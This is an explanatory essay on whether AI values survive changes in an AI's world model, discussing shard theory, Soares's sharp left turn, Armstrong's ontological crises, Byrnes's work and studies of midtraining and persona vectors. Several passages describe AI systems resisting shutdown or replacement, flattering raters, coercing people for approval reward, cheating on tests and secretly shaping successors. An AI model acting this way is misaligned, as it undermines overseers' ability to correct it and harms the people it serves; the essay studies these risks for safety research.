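De Blanc's programmer had to assign a utility to every state of the corridor. A programmer doing the same for diamonds would have to decide how pure a stone must be and which arrangements of carbon atoms count. Turner's robot never receives such a rule. The more strongly something activates its diamond concept, the more strongly the robot tends to approach it, so clear examples attract it most. If the same shard still guides the robot when it is far more intelligent, it will aim for futures that contain clear examples. It can make plenty of diamonds without deciding the borderline cases. Some people come to value diamonds without a precise definition, so Turner inferred that there must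 be some way to do this.

The robot might instead look for something that activates its diamond concept unusually strongly without being a diamond. Millidge raised a similar problem about planners that exploit errors in a learned utility function. Turner expected the robot to do this a little by accident, but not on purpose, because it would judge a plan to do so by its current values. Similarly, someone who likes spending time with friends doesn't plan to have an intense daydream about them, because a daydream isn't time with friends. This answer depends on the world model distinguishing the daydream from the real thing.

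### A robot that learns it is on a server farm

Turner ended with a list of open questions, one of which concerns a sudden ontological shift. The robot has taken itself to be a body in a room, then discovers that its computations are spread across a server farm. Turner asked whether its values about being near diamonds would still activate properly.

In this case, the discovery changes the robot's concept of itself, and so what counts as "near", but may leave its diamond concept unharmed. In the two-shard example, the robot has an 88 percent probability of walking to a diamond in view when no game is under way. If the discovery cuts the diamond shard's activation from 1 to 0, both totals are 0 and the probability falls to 50 percent. The shard's bid of 2 remains but has no effect. A shard for producing diamonds might be less affected, because the value of making one doesn't depend on where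 the robot is.

Turner thought that more thinking would resolve the question, but the question exposes a weakness in the premise that change happens in small steps. Many tiny updates may lead up to the robot's discovery, but the robot can still make the discovery all at once, before any reward reconnects its values to its new idea of itself.

### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects capabilities to outrun values in general, thought the story would fail earlier. Training only on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that walks to diamonds. Harder tasks might make it intelligent, but their rewards would also reinforce goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that the harder tasks also end with diamonds, so they strengthen the diamond shard along with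 any others, and that an agent that cares about both games and diamonds will still make diamonds.

Lang's formula shows how the diamond shard could still lose its influence. When the robot meets a new kind of maze, training can either extend the diamond shard's bids to cover it, or lower the shard's activation in such mazes and build a new shard to solve them. If training lowers the activation in enough situations, the diamond shard may lose all its influence. Turner accepted that this could happen but considered it a matter of degree, since people don't usually lose their important values when they try a fun new activity.

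Soares also expected the robot to become interested in related things, such as glittering objects, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why it wouldn't be interested in these as well as in diamonds, but agreed that one of the main risks was that the diamond shard might not form properly. The maze network learned a mixture of this kind, going to the corner as well as to the cheese, because the two were always close together in training.

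In his last objection, Soares saw no reason to expect that a robot with many shards would settle on diamonds after reflecting on its values. People have values that apply only in certain situations and conflict with one another. Most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill 100,000 others one at a time, for example, but someone can still drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, a person might decide to care more about distant victims or less about nearby ones. The strongest feeling doesn't always win, since someone who loves mocking a rival group might give it up because of a faint unease.

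Turner replied that if the robot makes its decisions mainly on the basis of diamonds, it will reject any new set of values that leads to fewer of them. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the diamond shard controls the robot's decisions while it reflects. One reader thought that shards for doing science or seeking power would have an advantage, because they are closely tied to the planning that reflection uses. Another suggested treating reflection as one more context in which trainers could reward the robot for favoring diamonds. In Lang's terms, the dispute is about the diamond shard's a(o) when o is a situation in which the robot is thinking about itself. Rewards for solving mazes may do little to raise that value. Turner still considered reflection a real worry.

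### Steiner's missing choices

In *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023), Charlie Steiner argued that accounts like Turner's leave out the decisions that matter most. If the training tasks are too simple, an AI meant to learn human values may learn rules that never refer to people. If the tasks get hard too quickly, the AI may learn shortcuts. Steiner gave the example of a chess beginner who plays only against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and earns a reward for each captured piece, so the beginner will learn to trade pieces but still won't win.

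The timing of reflection also matters. An AI that starts protecting its values too early will lock in crude ones, while one that starts too late will already be exploiting flaws in the reward. Steiner didn't think anyone knew how to control the timing.

Turner considered it plausible that values form so robustly that most reasonable choices would work. When Steiner asked how anyone would learn that, Turner distinguished a method that works from one that people know will work. Steiner replied that developers still have to make the choices, and that the chance of success shrinks rapidly as the number of choices grows. With ten independent choices, each 90 percent likely to be good enough, all ten would be good enough only about 35 percent of the time. Steiner recommended studying how different training sequences affect what AIs learn in video games and simulated robotics, where researchers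 could test their predictions.

### What gradualists need from shard theory

Gradualists need only part of shard theory to be true. Learned values must depend on concepts in the world model, and reward must strengthen the concepts that guided the rewarded behavior. Early learning must also give those concepts a lasting advantage, and rewards must continue while the world model changes.

The gradualist argument doesn't depend on shard theory being right about the human brain, or on the values handshake, since co-adaptation could keep several conflicting values up to date. It may not even require shards, because a network whose values didn't divide into shards could still adjust them as its concepts changed. In *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022), Millidge asked why behavior should split into separate shards, and what it would mean for them to compete inside a neural network. Millidge's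 best guess was that the theory makes several empirical claims about the representations that form in large networks during reinforcement learning. Lang found the definition of a shard so broad for ordinary reinforcement learning that it was hard to draw testable predictions from it, and reported that Turner had come to think that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake.

The gradualist argument might even be stronger without shards. If each shard is active only in certain contexts, rewards in other contexts will do little to correct it. Suppose that the pattern for a concept turns by 1° with each update, as in the honesty example, but the shard that relies on it is active in only one update out of ninety. By the time training can correct the shard, the pattern has turned by 90° and the concept's value has fallen to 0.

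## The case that values can be left behind

In that example, the shard loses its value because correction comes too late. Critics of the gradualist argument think that in many important cases no correction would come at all. They can accept that an AI's values depend on the same representations as its beliefs, but they deny that whatever improves the beliefs will also maintain the values.

### What corrects a belief and what corrects a value

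Training repaired honesty in the two-unit network with the update w ← w + (1 − w·h)h. The 1 is the target value for honesty. The network can't discover that number by studying the world, so somebody has to supply it through the reward. Beliefs don't need a trainer in the same way. If an AI predicts that a bridge will survive a storm and the bridge falls, the AI can learn from its error without supervision.

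Suppose a model has learned to favor logarithms that start with 2 because such answers were unusually common in its training data. This habit later leads it to use a wrong logarithm while designing a suspension bridge, and its simulation of the bridge in a storm gives absurd results. The model traces the mistake and redoes the calculation without the habit. Nobody has to intervene, because the habit was interfering with the model's own goal.

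Suppose that raters meant to reward kindness but often gave higher scores to flattery, and the model came to value both seeming kind and making people dependent on it. The model may notice this about itself, but whether it changes depends on what it already wants. It could drop the flattery, drop the kindness, or merge the two into a new trait, and no failed simulation will show which choice was right.

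People show the same difference. A rush of adrenaline helps someone escape a tiger but not pass a math test, so students learn to calm themselves down. The desire for sex evolved because it led to reproduction. Contraception prevents that, yet hardly anyone regards the desire as an error to fix.

Critics add that capabilities can survive careless training better than values can. If someone accidentally replaced a model's weather data with Spanish Wikipedia, the model would still learn something useful, but a similar mistake in the reward may teach it the wrong values. Training might even select against the right ones. A model with humanlike empathy might get distracted during its ten millionth calculus problem by whether it should be doing something else, and so score worse than a model with stranger aims that stays focused.

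Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), used this asymmetry to explain the sharp left turn. He argued that many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so general competence acts as an "attractor well" that a system slides into once training has pushed it far enough. The system's aims can vary independently of its competence, and nothing comparable pulls them toward the ones its makers prefer.

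Soares imagined a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulations. One AI pursues objectives that its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well. Then its abilities start to extend far beyond its training. It still avoids wishful thinking, as the company taught it to, because wishful thinking is a mistake in any task. But it no longer accepts being shut down, because staying on helps a system achieve almost any goal.

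The AI in this story may understand what shutdown means, so it may not be having an ontological crisis. Its new abilities give it a reason to work around what it was taught. Gradualists therefore have to show that training will both keep values attached to changing concepts and overcome such incentives.

Soares's evidence was mostly the analogy with human evolution, and Soares said in advance that an AI's good answers to moral questions would be weak evidence against the argument. Most of the warning signs Soares expected had already appeared, so little was left that could persuade a skeptic before it was too late. Soares allowed that a better technical understanding of intelligence could refute the argument, and that AIs passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn might weaken it. AIs have become far more capable since 2022, but Soares didn't specify the thresholds.

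### Millidge's reply

Millidge's *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* reverses the comparison. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to bring it about. Most people know they don't want a super-plague, for example, though hardly anyone knows how to make one. An AI that has learned human preferences may therefore already have suitable preferences about things nobody can do yet. When it is unsure, it can ask someone or act cautiously.

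If Millidge is right, an AI's values need less correction than critics suppose, because they already cover much of what it will discover. But this reply assumes that training made the AI hold those values, not just know about them. The model that learned to flatter people might know exactly what its raters would have wanted on reflection and still flatter them.

The reply also assumes that people's existing preferences apply to the new situation. A super-plague is new, but the disease and death it causes are familiar. An ontological crisis changes the terms in which people would state a preference, so it may be unclear what anyone wants.

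Pope's answer, that developers can supervise training in a way evolution never could, has a similar limit. Supervision only helps if the supervisors recognize the mistake, and in the flattery example they made it themselves.

Gradualists have a better response to one part of the evolutionary argument. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that genes could more easily build taste buds and connect them to an existing reward system than attach rewards to a complex concept like nutrition. People therefore evolved to want tasty food, even when it isn't nourishing. Developers can instead try to attach a language model's dispositions to a concept it already has, such as honesty. Values attached to a concept should extend to more situations than values attached to a taste, as long as the concept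 remains coherent.

### When a concept comes apart

Stuart Armstrong's work on *concept extrapolation*, the skill of extending a goal's concepts to situations its makers never considered, deals with cases where the concept isn't coherent. *Value generalisation theory of change* describes what Armstrong calls model splintering, in which the new features of a better model can cause an ontological crisis. Nobody can define human suffering for every possible future, down to the level of quantum fields, but "prevent human suffering" is still meaningful because people know what it means in typical situations and have some sense of how to extend it to new ones.

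One of Armstrong's examples is an agent that wants to maximize pleasure over time and then learns about relativity. In classical physics, everyone's clock runs at the same rate. In relativity, the clock of someone traveling at about 87 percent of the speed of light runs half as fast as Earth's, so 40 happy years for the traveler last 80 years on Earth. If the agent measures the length of a happy life by Earth's clock, it should send happy people into space at very high speed. If it adds up the happiness that people experience during a fixed period on Earth, travel at that speed halves the total, and the agent should stop people from moving.

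The agent can't determine from past experience which measure to use. Over 40 years of nonstop flight at the speed of an airliner, the effect of speed on a passenger's clock would be less than half a millisecond. Both measures agree about every happy life in the training data, so a trainer who looked only at those data would have no reason to correct either one. The agent would still have to choose between them even if it learned relativity in small steps.

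Armstrong also sorted ontological crises by how dangerous they would be if nobody managed to contain them:

| What happens to the AI | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| It can no longer make sense of the world | Very unlikely, since its own reasoning led to the new model | None |
| Its goals become nonsense that it can't affect | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| Its goals become alien, but it can act on them | People may be able to detect the change | Very high |
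| Its goals resemble the old ones, with a lot of noise | People would find the change difficult to detect | Maximal |
| Its goals resemble the old ones, with a little noise | Some safety precautions may still work | High |

Readers questioned the low rating in the second row. An AI that could barely affect what it valued might still gather resources on the off chance they would help. Even if its main goals stopped working, a subsystem, such as one that manages memory, might keep running and end up directing the whole AI.

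For gradualists, the last two rows matter most. In both, the AI still has well-defined goals and acts on them, so its values need never stop referring to something. The gradualist conclusion could therefore be true of an AI in Armstrong's most dangerous category.

One reader of Armstrong's list gave what may be the best gradualist reply, which is that an AI has to apply its learned values to new cases all the time, well before any crisis. If it extends them sensibly in those cases, it will very probably do so in a crisis too. This assumes that a crisis is a harder version of an ordinary new case. Relativity doesn't fit that assumption well, because no ordinary case would have shown whether the agent preferred one clock to the other.

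Another possible reply is that the AI doesn't have to extend its concepts as people would. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motivations only have to produce safe behavior on the inputs it actually meets that give it a chance to go rogue. An agent might choose the wrong clock and do no harm, provided it still refused to send people into space against their will. The reply then depends on the concept of consent surviving when the concept of time does not. The essay concedes that it leaves some standard worries unanswered, including that an AI with long-term goals will find the nearest harmful plan its scruples don't rule out.

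### Byrnes on beliefs and desires that learn separately

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, studies a hypothetical kind of AI that would learn the way the human brain does. It would use *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which a world model predicts the results of plans and a value function rates them, much as in the agent Cannell describes.

Byrnes explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that such an AI would continuously run two learning algorithms. One improves the AI's beliefs by checking them against sensory input, and the other adjusts its desires according to reward. Similarly, a person who learns that the capital of Uganda is Kampala gains a belief without any change in desires, while a person who tries a new activity and enjoys it gains a new desire. Desires still apply to concepts in the world model, so the two are connected, but different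 signals update them.

This view contradicts the gradualist premise that the same training process updates the world model and the values. Byrnes contrasts it with the view of John Wentworth, who expects one large learned structure that contains both beliefs and desires. Other alignment researchers also expect something closer to the gradualist picture.

Byrnes once outlined what he called a mediocre plan for aligning such an AI. Designers would find the AI's concept of "human flourishing" and set its value very high. Byrnes compared the result to a person who comes to love the moon because their idol loves it. That person might collect moon trading cards, volunteer for a lunar mission and fiercely oppose a villain who wanted to blow up the moon. The designers would also need to stop later rewards from weakening the new desire.

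"Human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations. As the AI learns more and the world changes, those associations may separate until the concept no longer describes a coherent group of things. The AI would then somehow settle on what to care about, and its designers would not control the result. It might decide, for instance, that people who had radically altered their own bodies and minds no longer counted.

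Turner's diamond robot could ignore borderline diamonds because there were plenty of clear ones, but an AI that favored clear examples of human flourishing might try to keep people the way they are now. Byrnes hoped the AI would end up caring about something good but had no argument that it would, and by 2025 he had grown more pessimistic about the plan.

A gradualist would tell the designers to let rewards keep correcting the AI's desires. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) gives this idea some support. If an AI learns continuously, reward updates its value function after everything it does, so each new kind of action becomes part of its training as soon as it happens. Byrnes therefore thinks people often worry too much about how an AI's goals will generalize. The exceptions are irreversible actions, such as building another AI, and experiences the AI deliberately avoids, as some people never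 try cigarettes because they don't want to become addicted.

The reply works only if the reward keeps measuring what the designers intended. Byrnes doubts that any currently available reward function would do so. If human approval is part of the reward, a powerful AI could increase its reward by kidnapping people's families and demanding praise. More correction would then make the AI's desires fit the flaws in the reward more closely.

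Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which Omega, an all-powerful being, offers someone a button. Pressing it would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens and get the person's spouse a small bubble tea, and nobody would ever find out. Almost anyone would refuse. An AI rewarded only for its visible behavior might learn to accept such offers, because training would have rewarded every small misdeed that went unnoticed.

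In this account, people learn compassion around others and don't unlearn it when alone, because the brain then stops updating its model of other people's feelings. If that is right, human compassion lasts partly because correction pauses at the right times. Gradualists treat correction only as something that preserves values, so they need to explain which corrections would do so.

### Byrnes's position in 2026

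*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) presents the problem as a dilemma. If designers keep correcting an AI's desires, new technology will eventually create situations in which the reward no longer matches what they intended. If they stop, the AI's picture of the world will keep changing until the earlier corrections lose their original meaning.

Designers face a related dilemma over whether to fix an AI's values. They could lock in values such as the judgment that torture is bad, but the AI might then be brittle when its understanding changed, and its morality couldn't improve. Without the lock, nobody could predict what the AI would eventually want.

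Byrnes found every option hard to accept and had kept going back and forth between them. Byrnes tentatively chose to continue the corrections, leave values mostly unlocked, as they are in people, and rely on the AI's own foresight to protect the values it considers important. Gradualists recommend something similar, but Byrnes is much less hopeful than they are and expects even the most promising plan in the post to fail.

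The post also raises a problem for gradualists who use people as evidence. Byrnes thinks an AI could go through a severe ontological shift just by thinking hard about philosophy, and cites Wei Dai's 2012 essay on ontological crises in humans. Dai argued that losing faith in God is at most a mild crisis, because it removes gods from the believer's world but leaves people and matter. Moving to a world made only of microscopic particles is a much bigger change. If Dai is right, we can learn little about how values would fare in a severe crisis from believers who lose their faith, or from physics students who keep their everyday concepts.

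### AIs that go on learning by themselves

Byrnes distinguishes most sharply between today's language models and AIs that would keep learning on their own after deployment. *Foom & Doom 2* describes three ingredients of open-ended progress: producing new ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those. People have all three. Their brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago, but they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them new training data.

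In 2025, Byrnes saw little of this combination in publicly available language models. A model could build on its own ideas within a single context, the text it was working with, but lasting changes to its weights came from training that people had set up. Byrnes expects a future AI to change its weights constantly as it works things out. Even if its intentions were good at the start, "it becomes a different AGI as you run it". A weaker AI supervising it would have to learn the same new concepts to judge its work, so the supervisor's values might shift as well.

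To show what AI designers might face, Byrnes imagined a demigod called Ev who designed human drives 100,000 years ago, tested them in Africa and then left. On returning today, Ev finds people drinking cola, exploring video game worlds from their sofas and taking drugs to suppress the hunger that Ev gave them. The story avoids Pope's main complaint about the evolutionary analogy, since Ev chooses the drives directly, as AI developers choose a reward function, and people's behavior then develops through learning. But Ev never checks on anyone while away, and Byrnes agreed that supervision during learning could make a big difference.

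Pope expects such learning to have limits, because an AI can teach itself only where it is better at recognizing good work than at producing it. There it can make many attempts, score them and train on the best. Byrnes replied that the ability to recognize good work can also improve. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, and probably with better judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing.

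Pope's reply helps gradualists if the need for good judgment slows an AI's learning enough for people to keep up. Otherwise the asymmetry remains. A mathematician can learn from a contradiction that an idea is wrong, but it's less clear how an AI would learn that its judgment about values had gone wrong.

Some gradualists answer that progress will be smooth anyway, and that if each model is only 10 percent more capable than the last, methods that aligned the old model will probably work on the new one. This is reasonable when people build each model and can test it before building the next. But an AI that teaches itself could change a great deal between tests, even if no single change was large.

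Byrnes also thinks that language models behave well for a reason that wouldn't apply to other AIs. They learn mostly by imitating human text, and much of the decent behavior in that text is sincere. To show how much imitation contributes, Byrnes gave a partly invented example of a model's chance of producing a difficult proof:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
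| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 30% |

On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95 percent of the improvement. A brainlike AI would have no pretraining stage, so its desires would have to come from reward. Byrnes accepted that language models could become more dangerous too if reinforcement learning contributed much more of their ability.

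Byrnes was still defending this distinction in 2026. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) leaves open whether anyone can build a language model that learns continually. If someone did, Byrnes argued, the learning would come from code that gathered data and updated the weights in a loop, not from imitation. A post that July was titled *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*.

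If Byrnes is right, good behavior in today's language models is weak evidence about AIs that teach themselves, and Byrnes's strongest arguments are not direct objections to the gradualist account of language models as developers train them now.

### Where the two sides part

The disagreement comes down to six assumptions:

- Gradualists assume that the same updates shape an AI's world model and its values, while Byrnes expects separate learning processes in at least some future AIs.
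- They need concepts to change in small steps, whereas an AI may make several discoveries that add up to a new picture of the world before anything tests its values there.
- Correction must reach every important value before the gap grows too large to repair.
- New understanding must come mainly through training, although a deployed model can also gain it from its context or stored memory while its weights stay the same.
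- Whoever provides the feedback must still be able to recognize good behavior after the concepts have changed.
- The two sides also need to agree on what it means for a value to survive, since a value can go on guiding an AI's behavior after it has stopped meaning what people intended.

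## Whether values and world knowledge are learned together in language models

Language models only loosely fit the assumption that values and world knowledge are learned together. They learn most of what they know about the world in pretraining, while developers shape their conduct mostly in post-training.

Pretraining also uses far more text than the training that follows it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on about 550 billion tokens of text, most of it from the web, and then on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, which made up less than 1 percent of the total.

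### Values that attach to finished concepts

This order may help the gradualists. In the two-unit network, correcting only honesty while the patterns turned produced a strong dislike of long answers. Suppose instead that training does not change the values until the patterns have finished turning. The weights start at (0, 0), and a single update sets them to honesty's new pattern, (0, 1). Honesty then gets a value of 1 and length a value of 0, because no weight is left over from the earlier pattern.

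A model's concept of honesty also covers many more cases at the end of pretraining than it would early on, so a disposition attached to the later concept should apply more widely. Millidge expected post-training to work this way.

But the same order of training weakens the claim that values and world models change together. The world model changes most during pretraining, when developers usually aren't correcting the model's values, and it changes much less by the time they do. A well-behaved chatbot is therefore good evidence that developers can attach dispositions to concepts that have mostly stopped changing, but weak evidence that those dispositions would survive if the concepts started changing again.

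Developers can avoid an ontological crisis between model generations by repeating post-training on every new base model. Training then creates the values afresh, so they don't have to carry over from one world model to the next. This requires no co-adaptation, but it wouldn't help an AI that kept learning by itself.

In the AXRP interview, Pope said that the human reward system supervises our thinking throughout our lives, and that one that switched on only after childhood "would be absurd for a biological organism". By contrast, a language model mostly learns to predict, then gets "a little bit of RL on top". Pope thought that mixing prediction and RL would make a model's learning more like ours, and cited *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, a 2023 paper that adds preference signals to pretraining. A model trained like that would fit the gradualist description much better,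 since training would correct its values while its concepts were still forming.

### What a model learns from text about AIs

The stages aren't completely separate, because a model can pick up dispositions from ordinary pretraining text. Tice and colleagues built four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They asked each version to choose between two actions in thousands of invented scenarios. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values.

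The added documents in the last two rows of the table made up about 1 percent of the training text. The researchers based them on one set of scenarios and held back another set to see whether the effect would extend to it.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
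| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount, plus documents about AIs that misbehave | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount, plus documents about AIs that behave well | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on extra text about well-behaved AIs still made the misaligned choice 9 percent of the time on the first set of scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the version trained on the ordinary amount.

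This is fairly strong evidence that knowledge and dispositions can come from the same updates. Nobody rewarded these models for good conduct in pretraining. They learned what AIs tend to do, and when a language model is used as an AI assistant, it acts by predicting what an AI would do. This should worry gradualists a little, though, because new information about how AIs behave could directly change a model's conduct, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

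After post-training, the version trained on extra text about misbehaving AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the version trained on the ordinary amount. This is hard to explain if early dispositions simply persist. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on text about bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

### OpenAI's midtraining experiment

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. *Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and post-training when a model trains on a smaller, selected body of text.

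The researchers trained three copies of one pretrained model. The first was trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs behave well, and the second on the same number of documents in which AIs misbehave. Both sets came from data that Tice and colleagues had published. The third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and question answering, which used both worked examples and reinforcement learning. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

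On the scenario questions from the earlier study, the three models ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller. That order did not hold across seven chat tests, which covered behavior such as deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT traffic and willingness to blackmail someone. The model trained on text about good AIs and the model trained on text about bad AIs scored about the same on five of these tests, and each did better than the other on one of the remaining two. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set. On tests in which the models acted as agents, such as coding problems that are impossible to solve without cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

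These results favor the critics only moderately. They show that a disposition can look firmly established on questions close to the training text yet make no difference in realistic work. But it isn't clear that the model ever had a general disposition, because it may have learned only how to answer one kind of question. OpenAI also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents might have had more effect earlier in training.

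Critics also have to explain why scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as reinforcement learning went on, even though none of that training was about safety. At least in this model, more training on difficult tasks did not generally make behavior worse.

### What happens when later training supports the documents

Midtraining had a much larger effect in an Anthropic study, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's to a fondness for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on the same examples of these preferences. The first copy went on to prefer affordable options in art and transportation,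 while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

So the value that a model takes from an example can depend on what it has already learned. This strongly supports the idea that values are built out of the world model, at least in a toy case. The documents changed what the later training produced, but the researchers didn't change the model's understanding again afterward to see whether its values would change too.

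Li and colleagues also tested agents that discover they may soon be replaced and have a chance to do something harmful to prevent it. Training one model, Qwen2.5-32B, on documents about the intended principles and then on examples of conduct that fit them cut its rate of misaligned behavior from 68 percent to 5 percent, while either kind of training alone left the rate much higher.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) got a lasting improvement from documents about Claude's constitution, and the reinforcement learning that followed used tasks aimed at harmlessness. Later training kept supporting the values described in the documents in both Anthropic studies, but not in OpenAI's. Gradualists would predict this pattern, since they expect correction to preserve values. The studies also used different models, documents and tests, so the comparison suggests the gradualist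 explanation without establishing it. Researchers could test it by giving OpenAI's three models the same safety training and comparing them on the agent tests.

Kutasov and colleagues also found a gap between knowing about values and having them. Even after training on the documents, their models gave somewhat different answers about Claude's beliefs and their own. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a fictional test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A disposition attached to the concept of Claude may stop applying when the model thinks it is someone else, much as the diamond robot's values might stop activating when it learns that it is on a server farm.

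### Character traits as directions in the network

We can't tell from the order of training where a network stores its values. They might use the same representations as its knowledge or sit in a separate part that training added later. The most direct evidence comes from work on *persona vectors*.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) explains how to find one. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as flattery, and record the average pattern of activity. They prompt it again to show the opposite and subtract the second pattern from the first:

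v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

The result is a direction, v, in the space of possible activity patterns. Adding some of v to the model's activity while it writes, which is called *steering*, makes the model flatter people more, so v has a causal effect on behavior. Training on examples that strongly activate v also tends to produce models that flatter more, so researchers can use v to predict a change in character before they train.

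In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 saved copies of OLMo-3-7B from different points in pretraining to find out when such directions form for evil, flattery, rudeness and humor. A model at this stage can't reliably follow instructions about how to behave, so they described a character called Alex who, for example, meant to do harm, and let the model continue the story.

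Usable directions for the traits appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. The effect of the direction for evil leveled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The early directions still brought out the matching traits when the researchers added them to the finished chat model.

The directions moved a lot in between. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, an angle of about 73°. In the two-unit network, a turn this large would cut honesty's value from 1 to 0.3 if nothing corrected the weights. Some of the measured angle may be noise, because very early models write poor samples. But directions from neighboring copies stayed similar throughout, so the large turn seems to have come from many small ones, as gradualists expect. Most of the movement happened early, long before post-training.

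For broad character traits, this is good evidence that a model's conduct draws on representations it formed while learning about the world. It is weaker evidence about timing, because a model can have a direction for evil without yet being disposed to favor evil. A base model can use that direction to write a convincing villain. In post-training, developers influence how much the direction affects the assistant's own conduct. Moskvoretskii and colleagues write that this stage "only tunes its volume".

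Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, had already proposed a similar theory in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In related work, Anthropic recorded how three models represent 275 characters, from editors to ghosts, and found a direction in those representations that separates the Assistant from the rest. The direction looked very similar in the base versions the team checked, where it was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches.

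If this is right, a chatbot acquires much of its character as a set of associated traits. Developers who select a consultant-like assistant also get the other traits the model has learned to associate with consultants. Values acquired this way would be closely tied to the world model, but they would come more from selection than from gradual adjustment alongside the world model.

### Which values post-training changes

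Post-training affects some traits more than others. In OLMo-3, supervised training on example conversations reduced only rudeness. Evil and flattery fell at the next stage, *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The final reinforcement learning stage made little further difference.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked a different kind of value, the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Training on example conversations changed these positions quickly. When a small Llama model was trained on one popular dataset, its probability of answering neutrally about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of that training stage.

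Preference training afterward rarely changed the models' positions much. The better and worse answers in standard datasets usually expressed nearly the same views, so the training barely favored one view over another. When the researchers made pairs of answers with different views, preference training could change the models' positions. This may also explain why preference training reduced evil in OLMo-3, since preference data often contrast harmful answers with harmless ones.

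Both results give critics some support. An update can correct a value only if the feedback distinguishes it from the alternatives. Feedback may not test a real model's opinions on many subjects, just as it didn't test length in the two-unit network. Still, positions on political questions are a shallow measure of a model's values, and Bhatia and colleagues didn't examine the representations behind those positions.

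### An axis for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked in Qwen3-8B for something closer to the value function of reinforcement learning, an internal estimate of how likely the model's current approach is to succeed.

The researchers used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant plays a guessing game. The assistant rewrites a paragraph to satisfy a hidden rule, such as that the text must contain a dash, and the user answers +1 or −1. The researchers took the first paragraph the assistant wrote after working out the rule. For the dash rule, they subtracted Qwen's average activity before the dash from its average activity after it. They averaged this difference over all the conversations to get a direction, which they called the value axis.

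The axis also worked for 25 rules not used to build it. In more than 95 percent of comparisons, a token from after the rule was satisfied scored higher than one from before. Correct code generally scored higher than the same code with errors, and the score dropped just before the model abandoned a line of reasoning in a math problem.

Steering the model along the axis changed its behavior. Pushing the activity toward high value made Qwen say more often that its answer would be right, reconsider less, and write shorter code with fewer comments. Pushing it the other way made the model backtrack more and fill its code with rambling explanations.

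Preference training shifted these readings, although the training objective didn't include the axis. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The share of trials in which that word scored highest on the axis rose from 21 percent to 36.2 percent. When told to use their favorite word in variable names, the copies explained their code less, as if they had become more confident about the programming.

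This weakly favors the gradualists. A newly trained preference affected a general signal that the model also uses in mathematics and coding, which is hard to explain if training stores preferences separately. But the axis measures progress toward whatever goal the model currently has, so a model could presumably score high while making good progress toward something harmful. In another check, Jiang and colleagues raised an option's reading on the axis in the user's message, and the model didn't choose that option more often. The axis therefore seems to reflect the model's confidence in its own course and is weak evidence of what the model finds desirable, let alone of its morals.

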